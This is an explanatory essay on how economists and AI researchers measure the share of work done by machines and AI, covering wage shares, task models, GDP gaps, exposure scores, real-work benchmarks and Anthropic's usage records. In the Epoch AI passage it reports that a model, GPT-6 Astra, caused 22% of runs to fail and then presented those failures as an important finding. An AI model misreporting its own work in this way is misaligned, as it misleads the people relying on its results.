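Labour's share of cost is useful because it covers every stage at once. If machines replace workers, wages should make up a smaller part of the value that a factory adds. Jerome ranked 16 groups of industries from most to least mechanised, first by this measure and then by horsepower per worker. The two ranks were within two places of each other for ten of the groups, but differed much more widely for some of the others.

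| Industry, 1925 | Wages as share of value added | Rank | Horsepower per worker | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 16.8% | 1 | 0.32 | 16 |
| Chemicals | 22.5% | 2 | 7.83 | 2 |
| Textiles | 43.8% | 9 | 2.45 | 11 |
| Iron and steel | 47.1% | 13 | 8.83 | 1 |
| Leather | 47.3% | 14 | 1.31 | 15 |

Tobacco ranked first by wages largely because its workers were badly paid and heavy taxes inflated the value of its product. The iron and steel industry had the most horsepower because its materials were heavy, but it still needed many workers and paid them well. We can learn little about either industry's machines from its rank by wages.

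The wage measure also tracked change over time poorly. Wages went from 44.5% of value added in 1869 to 42.6% in 1923, while horsepower per worker more than tripled. Jerome concluded that changes in wage rates and in the prices of manufactured goods had hidden the effect of mechanisation.

He could do little with the value of equipment per worker, because few industries reported it and changing prices made old machinery hard to value. A related measure, capital per dollar of sales, was 93 cents in 1916 for window-glass factories that used cylinder machines and 75 cents for those that made glass by hand. Payments to labour were 47% of sales in the machine factories and 57% in the hand factories. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are modest given that only 2% of American window glass was still handmade by 1926.

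Jerome concluded that there was "no adequate single quantitative measure" of how far machines had replaced human effort, and that researchers should use several together. He particularly liked combining the share of output with the share of workers, because the first tends to understate the part played by hand labour and the second the part played by machines. For most industries, though, nobody had collected both.

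Jerome also mentioned that with some machines the worker has to keep up with the machine, while with others the worker decides when and how fast to use it. None of his five measures covers this difference. He thought it would be desirable to know how many people worked under each condition, but he did not try to count them.

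## Can machines' share of the work be read from income and GDP?

Changes in pay and prices made Jerome's wage measure a poor guide to mechanisation over time. Economists have since found a more basic problem, which is that machines' share of income can fall when they take over tasks and do them very cheaply.

### The task model

The task model goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira (1998), and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later developed it. In this model, producing anything takes many tasks, and firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose machines do a fraction b of the tasks, and a machine's cost of doing a task is p times a worker's. If p is 0.01, a machine does for one cent what a worker does for a dollar.

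Machines' income then depends on how much more of their output firms use because it is cheap. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily firms shift from one task's output to another's when relative prices change. If s is 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of a task's output leads firms to use about 0.5% more of it relative to the others.

For every unit of output from a human task, firms therefore use p^(−s) units from a machine task. Each unit costs p, so for every dollar they spend on a human task, they spend p × p^(−s), or p^(1−s), on a machine task. Machines do b of the tasks and people do the other 1 − b, which gives:

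Machines' share of income = b·p^(1−s) / (b·p^(1−s) + 1 − b)

The table applies this formula to an economy in which machines do 80% of the tasks at a hundredth of a worker's cost (b = 0.8, p = 0.01).

| Elasticity, s | Machine task's output per unit from a human task | Spending on it per dollar on a human task | Machines' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | $0.04 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 10 | $0.10 | 29% |
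| 1 | 100 | $1 | 80% |
| 2 | 10,000 | $100 | 99.8% |

If s is 1, firms use a hundred times as much of something that costs a hundredth as much. Their spending on it stays the same, so machines' income share equals their task share. If s is below 1, the tasks depend on one another. A parcel depot that could sort parcels for almost nothing would sort only a bit more, because somebody still has to drive the vans, and it would spend most of the savings elsewhere.

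Income alone is therefore not enough to work out how many tasks machines do. With s at 0.5, machines earn 29% of income whether they do 29% of the tasks at the same cost as workers, 80% at a hundredth of the cost, or 98% at a ten-thousandth. The formula also assumes that every task is equally important and that all income pays for work by people or machines, so it leaves out monopoly profits and land rent.

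### Why machines' income share can fall

In Zeira's original version, s is 1, so capital's share of income rises whenever machines take over more tasks. But Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that capital's share was fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, while machines took over a great many tasks.

Their explanation builds on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that are hard to improve, such as many services, grow. Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tasks. Machines take over more tasks, which raises their share of income, but their output also gets cheaper, which lowers that share if s is below 1.

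Computers seem to fit this account. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing than they did in 2000 but devote a smaller share of their income to it. The income figures come from statistics published in 2024, so they miss most of the boom in AI data centres.

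Jones and Tonetti also tried to estimate b, the share of tasks that machines do. They used Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool, to list the tasks in each sector and estimate which ones machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950. They then took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which implies they did about 80% of all tasks by 2023.

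Capital's share of income, which includes income from buildings and other assets as well as machines, averaged 35% over the period and reached 42% by the end. If machines do 80% of tasks and s is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the formula gives a 42% share only if machines do their tasks at about 9% of a worker's cost.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. In their model, then, capital kept its share only because machines kept taking over more tasks.

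Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the stable income shares differently. In their model, people find new work as machines take over the old. Suppose machines do eight of an economy's ten tasks and people then add two new ones. Machines' task share falls from 80% to 67%, although they still do the same eight tasks. With p at 0.01 and s at 0.5, their income share falls from 29% to 17%. According to an essay on BBVA OpenMind, a site run by the Spanish bank BBVA, this explanation requires that people keep gaining new tasks, because otherwise capital's share would start to rise.

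Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. A satellite-guided tractor, for instance, is a new way to till the soil. This simplifies their model, but their 80% estimate therefore leaves out work such as repairing computers, except where it fits under an older task.

### Inferring automation from the labour share

In work published in 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to infer automation from labour shares. When a machine takes over a task, the wages for that task disappear from the industry's costs, so the labour share should fall. They took the change in each industry's labour share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and machine costs would have caused if no tasks had moved between people and machines. They counted a negative remainder as displacement and a positive one as new tasks for people.

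Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60% to 54%, and s is 1. The method implies that machines made a net gain of six tasks in every hundred. Machines might have taken over six tasks, or 16 while people added ten new ones. Workers would experience these two cases very differently.

The labour share can also fall without a change in who does the work. If a firm pays $60 in wages out of $100 of income, then raises its prices by 11% and sells as much as before, its labour share falls from 60% to 54%. So a rise in market power can look like automation. Pay also affects the labour share, as it did in Jerome's tobacco factories.

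A country's labour share depends on its mix of industries. In Jones and Tonetti's data, workers received on average 80% of income in retail and 53% in software publishing. If an economy split equally between these two industries moved a tenth of its income from retail to software, its labour share would fall from 66.5% to 63.8% even if nothing changed inside any firm. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this problem by studying each industry separately, but an industry's labour share can still change when customers shift between firms with different labour shares.

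The official US labour share fell by about 11 percentage points between early 2000 and mid-2026. If s were 1 and nothing else affected the labour share, machines would have taken over a net 11 of every 100 tasks. But computers' share of income also fell for most of that time, so the income that workers lost didn't go to computers. Computers may still have displaced many workers, because a machine that takes over a job can cost far less than the worker's wage.

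The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) treat capital's rising share as strong evidence of "transformation", meaning explosive growth driven by AI. That makes sense if AI can replace people in nearly every task, since capital's share would then approach 100%. But the rise began long before generative AI, and rapid progress in AI could lower capital's share if s is below 1 and many tasks still need people. In May 2026, seven of the Lab's 12 indicators, including productivity growth, showed no evidence of transformation.

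Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $120,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 55%, average pay rises from $60,000 to $66,000. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that in a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular labour share. When the actual share is above that level, further automation lowers the share and raises wages.

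### Cost savings and productivity

Productivity is another place to look for machines' work. The usual rule is that the gain from a new technology equals the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the percentage cost saving. In the parcel depot, dispatching accounted for $200 of the $6,000 daily costs, or 3.3%, and the AI system did it for 95% less, so the gain was 3.2%.

Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied this rule to the United States in 2025 for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He estimated that work AI could automate accounts for 40% of labour income, assumed the same share for GDP, and expected firms to find 23% of that work worth automating. The work worth automating therefore comes to just over 9% of GDP. Studies of AI tools suggested an average saving of 25% in labour costs.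 If labour makes up about 60% of the cost of these tasks, the gain is 0.092 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 1.4%.

Arnon expected the affected share to grow to 15% of GDP and the savings to grow to 40% of labour costs, but he also expected adoption to take time. He projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

Those inputs now look dated. The studies of cost savings tested tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which may not indicate much about how much office work is worth automating. The 40% depends on a choice of definition. Acemoglu used the same ratings of tasks but left out those of which AI could do more than half but less than 90%, and his estimate was about half as large.

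Even with better inputs, the productivity gain would not measure machines' share of the work. If the depot's AI had cost $199 a day instead of $10, it would have taken over the same task but barely raised productivity. Jones and Tonetti point out that the gain is usually this small at the moment of automation. A firm switches to a machine as soon as it becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the switch saves very little. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

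For this reason, they give two very different answers for how much automation has contributed to growth. Its contribution is zero if they count only the moment of switching. But if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (the Solow residual).

The second answer depends heavily on the AI tool's judgments about which tasks machines did. If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and nearly all of the calculated effect disappears. It also depends on s. With s at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is at least 57%.

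### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use. To avoid counting the same thing twice, statisticians leave out intermediate inputs, which firms use up in making something else. If a bakery pays $100 for an AI service and sells its bread for $1,000, GDP includes the $1,000 but doesn't add the $100. According to *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), most AI output is left out of GDP in this way.

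Statisticians also struggle to isolate AI's contribution to GDP. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) report that the tables behind US GDP have separate entries for three kinds of woodworking saw blade but none for AI alone. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, and describe how it could build a separate account for AI, as it has for the marine economy. That account would cover the production of AI, such as making chips and writing software, but not how much work the AI then did.

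Korinek and McKelvey offer a different measure, "AI GDP". They imagine that all AI computing happens on an island that buys electricity and labour from the rest of the economy and sells AI services to it. They estimate that the American part of this island produced about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. That was 145% more than in 2024 in money terms, but about 2,600% more after they adjusted for falling prices and better quality. The second figure depends on treating higher scores on AI tests as more output, and they acknowledge that the link between scores and economic value is uncertain.

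Imports hide more of AI's effect. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds a large gap in the statistics involving Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips. In its simplified example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which puts it in a server and sells the server to an American data centre for $50,000. GDP includes the $50,000 as investment and subtracts the same amount as imports, so the purchase adds nothing to the total.

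But Nvidia added $30,000 of that value in the United States by designing the chip, and this should appear as an American export. Customs records don't include it, because the finished chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it, and no foreign company paid separately for the design. Taiwan's statisticians also leave out the $30,000, so it is missing from the world's total.

Epoch AI estimates that this gap has reduced measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, which is large compared with the latest quarterly growth rate of 1.5%. If Nvidia keeps growing at its recent pace, the gap could reach almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

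Nvidia's profits are part of gross domestic income, so they lower workers' share of it. Nvidia made about $120 billion before tax in the United States in 2025, enough to lower that share by roughly 0.2 percentage points. This reduction reflects how much customers will pay for scarce chips, and it would be the same if half the chips sat idle.

Building data centres can also raise GDP before AI does any work in them. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about one percentage point of that. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the boom in share prices, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the effect to about 0.6%.

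Furman's 0.3% is the total effect on the size of the economy, whereas Epoch AI's 0.3 points are growth missing from one year's statistics. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. The price of those imports includes Nvidia's American profits, so his estimate would presumably be higher if GDP counted those profits.

Neither of Furman's figures includes productivity gains from using AI. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large." Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI companies now produce a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

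GDP also misses free use, because there is no payment to record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to value it by asking Americans how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average among users was $98 in 2025 and $125 in early 2026. Multiplied by 12 months and the number of users, these averages give a consumer surplus (the benefit beyond what people pay) of $112 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion a year in early 2026.

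The median user, however, wanted only $11.40 in 2026, so a minority who place a very high value on AI account for most of the total. The survey also measures what access is worth to people whether they use it for work, such as drafting contracts, or for entertainment. The $172 billion can't simply be added to GDP, because GDP also excludes the consumer surplus from other goods, such as bread and electricity.

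### AI spending and the wage bill

A more direct approach is to compare what people spend on AI with what employers pay workers. Furman's figures imply a US economy of about $34 trillion a year. Workers receive about half of the income, so employers pay around $17 trillion in wages and benefits. Korinek and McKelvey put US revenue from AI services in 2025 at $164 billion, or about 1% of this amount.

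The $164 billion is a rough estimate. Korinek and McKelvey estimated the cost of all AI computing in the country at $219 billion, assumed half went to serving users, and multiplied that half by 1.5 to allow for the companies' margins. Reported sales are much lower. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $44 billion a year by early 2026, or 0.3% of the wage bill.

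The two figures differ partly because the larger one covers much more than chatbots and agents. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Much of the rest presumably goes to choosing adverts, recommending videos and similar uses, which few people would count as taking over a worker's tasks.

Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose AI spending is 1% of the wage bill, and consider only the tasks that either people or AI do. If AI costs as much as a worker, it does about 1% of these tasks. If s is 0.5, AI does 9% of them when it costs a hundredth as much as a worker, and half when it costs a ten-thousandth as much. Since AI prices are falling quickly, the amount of work AI does could grow greatly while spending on it hardly changes.

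The ratio would still be useful because it shows that people are paying for AI, whereas exposure only shows that they could use it. A rise from 1% to 20% while prices were falling would be strong evidence that AI was doing much more work. But it wouldn't show whether AI was replacing workers or helping them, since a programmer's coding assistant adds to AI spending even if she keeps her job and all her tasks.

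It would show even less about who makes decisions. After the parcel depot replaces its dispatcher, it spends $10 a day on AI and $3,800 on wages. AI spending is therefore about 0.3% of the wage bill, but the AI makes half of the depot's decisions.

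## What share of work tasks could AI do?

Researchers can go through work tasks and ask which ones AI could do, instead of working backwards from pay and spending. Some judge each task from its written description, which produces an exposure score. Others give AI systems real assignments and grade the results. The two methods can give different results, and so can two tests of the same kind. In one test from autumn 2025, the best AI matched or beat a human expert on nearly half the assignments. In another, the best AI completed one in 40 freelance projects.

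### How an exposure score is made

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). People and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, rated 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it took, the same threshold Mouchel and colleagues later used. It counted as exposed with extra software if saving that much time would require additional software built around the model. All other tasks counted as unexposed.

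To score an occupation, the researchers gave each directly exposed task 1 point, each task that needed extra software half a point, and every other task zero. They averaged these points, giving tasks that O\*NET calls "core" a weight of 1 and "supplemental" tasks a weight of one half. An occupation with eight core tasks and two supplemental ones has a total weight of nine, so each directly exposed core task adds about 11 percentage points to its score.

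Human raters judged 15% of all tasks to be directly exposed, or 47% if tasks that needed extra software were included. The study counts those additional tasks as half exposed, as a rough allowance for the cost of building the software. The share of American workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% if the additional tasks count for nothing, 19% if they count for half, and 49% if they count in full. The study's most quoted figure, 80%, is the share of workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, so it doesn't mean that AI could do 80% of the work.

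The 15% estimate is also less reliable than it looks. People and GPT-4 agreed about direct exposure on 81% of tasks, but two raters who marked 15% and 14% of tasks at random would agree on 75%, because both would leave most tasks unmarked. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, which implies that GPT-4 marked about a third of the tasks that people marked. The 47% estimate for the broader category is more reliable, because people and GPT-4 agreed on 82% of tasks, when chance alone would give about 50%.

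Part of the problem was that the human raters mostly judged general activities without knowing which occupation they belonged to. To "execute sales or other financial transactions," for example, a casino cashier handles cash, while an online merchant sends email confirmations.

### Counting tasks or counting hours

The choice of weights can greatly change the estimate for an occupation, as it does for massage therapists. Under Eloundou and colleagues' rule and weights, 44% of their tasks are exposed, including writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists, but not massage itself. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the exposed tasks take up only 16% of a massage therapist's working time, or just over an hour of a seven-hour day.

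The researchers calculated the time spent on each task by multiplying how often workers do it by how long it takes. O\*NET's surveys cover frequency but not duration. When the researchers asked a language model for durations, the answers added up to more hours than people work. They instead had GPT-5.2 pick the longer task in each of many pairs, then looked for durations that fitted the resulting ranking and added up to a seven-hour day.

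| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Actuaries are far more exposed to AI than massage therapists when exposure is measured by time, because actuaries spend most of the day on analysis and calculation. Their unexposed tasks, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, take up little of the day. Massage therapists look more exposed when exposure is measured by number of tasks.

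Switching to a time-based measure lowered exposure for most occupations but raised it for the most exposed ones. It also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Those that dropped out included bookkeeping clerks, travel agents and telemarketers, and those that came in included statisticians, economists and actuaries. A government deciding whom to retrain would pick quite different people depending on which list it used.

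The time estimates are rough. Workers in five occupations ranked their own tasks by how long they take, and the method's rankings agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's did. This supports the order of the tasks but not the estimated minutes for each. In 64% of occupations, the researchers had to discard part of the ranking to make the hours add up. I trust the finding that actuaries are more exposed than massage therapists, but not the exact figure of 89%.

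How often workers do a task is, on its own, a poor guide to how much of their day it takes, because people tend to do short tasks often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two in most occupations. In the occupations where they did find a correlation, it was negative on average.

### Cognitive, physical and legal obstacles

A task may be out of AI's reach because it is too hard to think through, requires physical work, or is restricted by a rule. A single exposure score can't show which of these obstacles applies. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) rates each one separately from 0 to 4. It keeps the older question of what it would take for AI to halve the time a task takes, but asks it about 2026 models, which can read images and use software. Eloundou and colleagues had assumed a model that could take in only about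 2,000 words of text.

They also split up tasks that combine different activities. Diagnosing a faulty heating system, for example, takes judgment but no physical contact, while repairing it takes less thought but more manual skill, in an unpredictable space. Splitting O\*NET's tasks gave 23,850 items. Three language models rated each item, and where their ratings differed, they read one another's reasoning and rated it again.

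The cognitive scale rates a task by how fully a manual could explain it. At level 1, a complete manual is possible. At level 2, a manual can only give guidelines, and two good workers might reach different but equally valid results. At level 3, a manual can only refer the reader to a specialist. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga judge that AI could do tasks up to level 2.

| Requirement | Share of US labour time that meets it |
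|---|---|
| Cognitive difficulty no higher than level 2 | 93.7% |
| Also needs no physical contact or presence | 44.7% |
| Also faces no legal or professional barrier | 40.2% |

The main result, 40.2%, is therefore the share of labour time that passes all three tests. If only AI's cognitive ability mattered, the share would be about 94%. Physical requirements are by far the largest obstacle, excluding about half of all labour time.

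Regulation removes only 4.5 points, partly because the physical test had already excluded many regulated tasks, such as surgery. Another reason is that the raters asked whether rules stop a professional from using AI, not whether they stop AI from replacing the professional. For example, a nurse needs a licence to give controlled drugs, but no law stops her from using AI to write up her notes.

The 40.2% depends heavily on where AI's cognitive limit lies. If AI could handle only tasks with a complete manual, the figure would be 16.2%. The three models disagreed most often about this boundary, between levels 1 and 2, and did so for 18% of items. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe level 2 as within AI's current reach in one place and about a year away in another. They never had an AI do any of the tasks, so they judged the limit from its performance elsewhere.

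Setting the limit higher makes surprisingly little difference. Even an AI that could do any thinking task could do only 48.9% of work by labour time, before accounting for regulation, because the rest requires some physical presence. Like the share of physical work, this measure can capture little further progress in AI's ability to do thinking tasks.

The older scores also largely reflect whether a task is physical. Using only that fact, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga could predict with 81% accuracy whether GPT-4 had rated a task as unexposed in 2023. This helps explain how studies of such different AI systems can both produce estimates of roughly half, and the similar estimates don't mean that AI stopped improving between the studies.

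### Testing AI on real work

Researchers can also give AI the work itself instead of rating descriptions of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 assignments that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The assignments cover 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Each includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own finished product, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. An assignment takes an expert seven hours on average.

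Other experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the professional's, without being told which was which. On the 220 assignments they graded, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

The 47.6% score shows that the AI's work was close in quality to one expert's, not that AI could do 47.6% of the tasks. If two equally good experts were compared this way, each would win or tie at least half the time, even if both could do every task. The score is also imprecise, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since that test, so a current one would presumably score much higher.

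The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients had paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs at pro*, it has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, from 358 freelancers. The work includes architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The rate is meant to show whether a paying client would accept the AI's work.

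When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, helped by better software for running the models. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

These rates give small and large projects equal weight. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the best agent at launch had earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. Its six successful projects were worth $287 on average, compared with $600 for all projects. The 41.3% rate could also be lower if measured in dollars.

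Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, wanted a test tied directly to O\*NET's tasks and cheap enough to run thousands of times. They generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine occupations and gave them to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each scenario required the model to use software tools in the right order, for example looking something up and passing the result to another program. Kimi averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the overall procedure, but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly.

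A wrong tool call can spoil a whole job. If a job needs five calls and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, all five will be right only 8% of the time. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools, and a language model did the grading, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes AI makes than of how much office work it can do.

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures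 as an important finding about the models it was studying.

In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models, including Fable 5.2. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The result is partly due to how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because AI usually did it acceptably on the first attempt and Epoch AI had begun to automate it. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its pass rate will stay low no matter how much work AI takes over.

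### Why the results differ

| Test | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | At least as good as one expert's version | 47.6% of assignments (autumn 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | At least as good as the professional's, and acceptable to a client | 2.5% of projects (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Open Source Economic Index | Correct use of software tools | About 60% of tool calls (2026) |
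| Epoch AI's trial | Everything expected of an employee | 65% of criteria, no complete tasks (October 2026) |

The kind of work probably explains much of the 19-fold gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores. GDPval's assignments mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require video, audio or three-dimensional models, which were much harder for the AI of the time. Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of the gap to each team creating its own tasks. Progress in AI can't explain the gap, because the two benchmarks came out within weeks of each other.

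GDPval's assignments are also unusually self-contained. Each request includes all the context the AI needs, and the AI has no client to question or colleague to persuade. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context, the models did worse. At Epoch AI, where the models had to gather context themselves, they did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones such as planning an experiment.

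Scores also depend on the standard used to judge the work. When the AI's work is compared with one expert's, the expert's mistakes help the AI. A standard based on a client's needs doesn't become easier to meet when another freelancer makes mistakes. Tech Brew reported that some agents submitted corrupt or empty files, which no client would accept. But the Remote Labor Index also compares the AI's work with one professional's, so its standard is closer to GDPval's than the scores suggest.

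Partial credit makes an even bigger difference. If each task has ten criteria and the AI has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet 65% of them on average but all ten on only about 1% of tasks. Some tasks are easier than others, so the criteria aren't really independent, but the gap between the two scores can still be very large. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from thousands of scattered emails, messages and transcripts. The model that met the largest share of criteria, Claude Fable 5, met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

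High exposure to AI doesn't guarantee that AI will do the work well. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure was highest in occupations that involve programming and writing. But Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that, in tests by MIT researchers, AI succeeded less often at legal and IT work than at the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance workers.

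### From capability to use

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not show which tasks it is worth using for. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Checking the AI's work also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries AI first and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the task takes her seven hours and checking the AI's attempt takes one. She then spends an average of 4.5 hours if the AI succeeds half the time, but 7.3 hours if it succeeds one time in ten, which is longer than doing the task without AI.

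Someone also has to answer for mistakes. Fortune reports that Deloitte, the consulting firm, produced reports for government clients in Australia and Canada that were full of fabrications. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that professional standards or liability risk restrict the use of AI in tasks that take up 11.5% of US labour time. People may not use AI even where nothing prevents it. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite Anthropic research in which language models could in theory speed up 94% of computing and mathematical tasks, but Claude's actual use covered only 33%.

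Finally, we can learn little from capability scores about who makes the choices. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a person had decided what to make and written the brief before the AI started. Exposure scores cover more tasks that involve choosing. By Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's ratings, 27.9% of US labour time goes to level 2 tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. These tasks often involve weighing reasonable alternatives, and an AI that took them over completely would make those choices as well. But a task can count as exposed even if AI doesn't do it alone. Choosing routes at the parcel depot would count whether the AI chose them or only suggested them to a dispatcher who made every final choice.

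## What do AI companies' usage records show?

Exposure scores and tests don't measure how much people use AI. The companies that run the models have more direct evidence, because every request passes through their computers. Anthropic has published analyses of its records since February 2025, and Google published its first in July 2026. Both companies found that people use AI for at least some tasks in most occupations, but for only about a fifth to a quarter of the tasks in a typical occupation.

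### From a conversation to a task

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The first, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), analysed a million conversations from one week in December 2024. It used Clio, a system in which Claude summarises and sorts the conversations. According to *Clio* (2024), the system reveals overall patterns in millions of conversations without human reviewers having to read them.

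A small Claude model first judges whether a conversation might involve an occupational task. If so, Claude matches the conversation to one of the nearly 20,000 tasks in O\*NET. That list is too long to give the model at once, so the researchers had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top and 474 narrower ones below them. Claude picks a broad category, then a narrower one, then a single task. For example, it might match a request to fix a faulty script to information technology, then to programming and debugging, and then to modifying software to correct errors.

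The researchers then count the conversations for each task and add them up by occupation. When several occupations share a task, the researchers divide its conversations equally among those occupations. To protect privacy and reduce noise, they drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts.

To check the results, people read 150 conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback. They judged the final task assigned to the conversation acceptable in 86% of cases and the broad category acceptable in 95%.

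Claude also labels conversations as automation or augmentation, depending on how the user and the AI worked together. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion, such as formatting a document, or only passes back results, such as error messages from a program. It counts as augmentation if the user asks Claude to explain a subject, has it check finished work, or develops something together with it, for example by asking for help drafting a marketing strategy and then asking for more concrete metrics. In another check of 150 conversations, people agreed with 91% of these labels.

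The categories are hard to tell apart, though. Anthropic counts asking for a more casual version of an email as automation, and the marketing example seems little different.

### Automation and augmentation since 2025

| Conversations from | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Automation in business traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 41% | 56% | no data |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
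| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |

The chat shares don't quite add up to 100% because some conversations fit neither category. Handa and colleagues originally reported the first pair as 43% and 57%.

In September 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) showed that automation had overtaken augmentation in chat for the first time. In the next *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that augmentation was ahead again by November. They suggested that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

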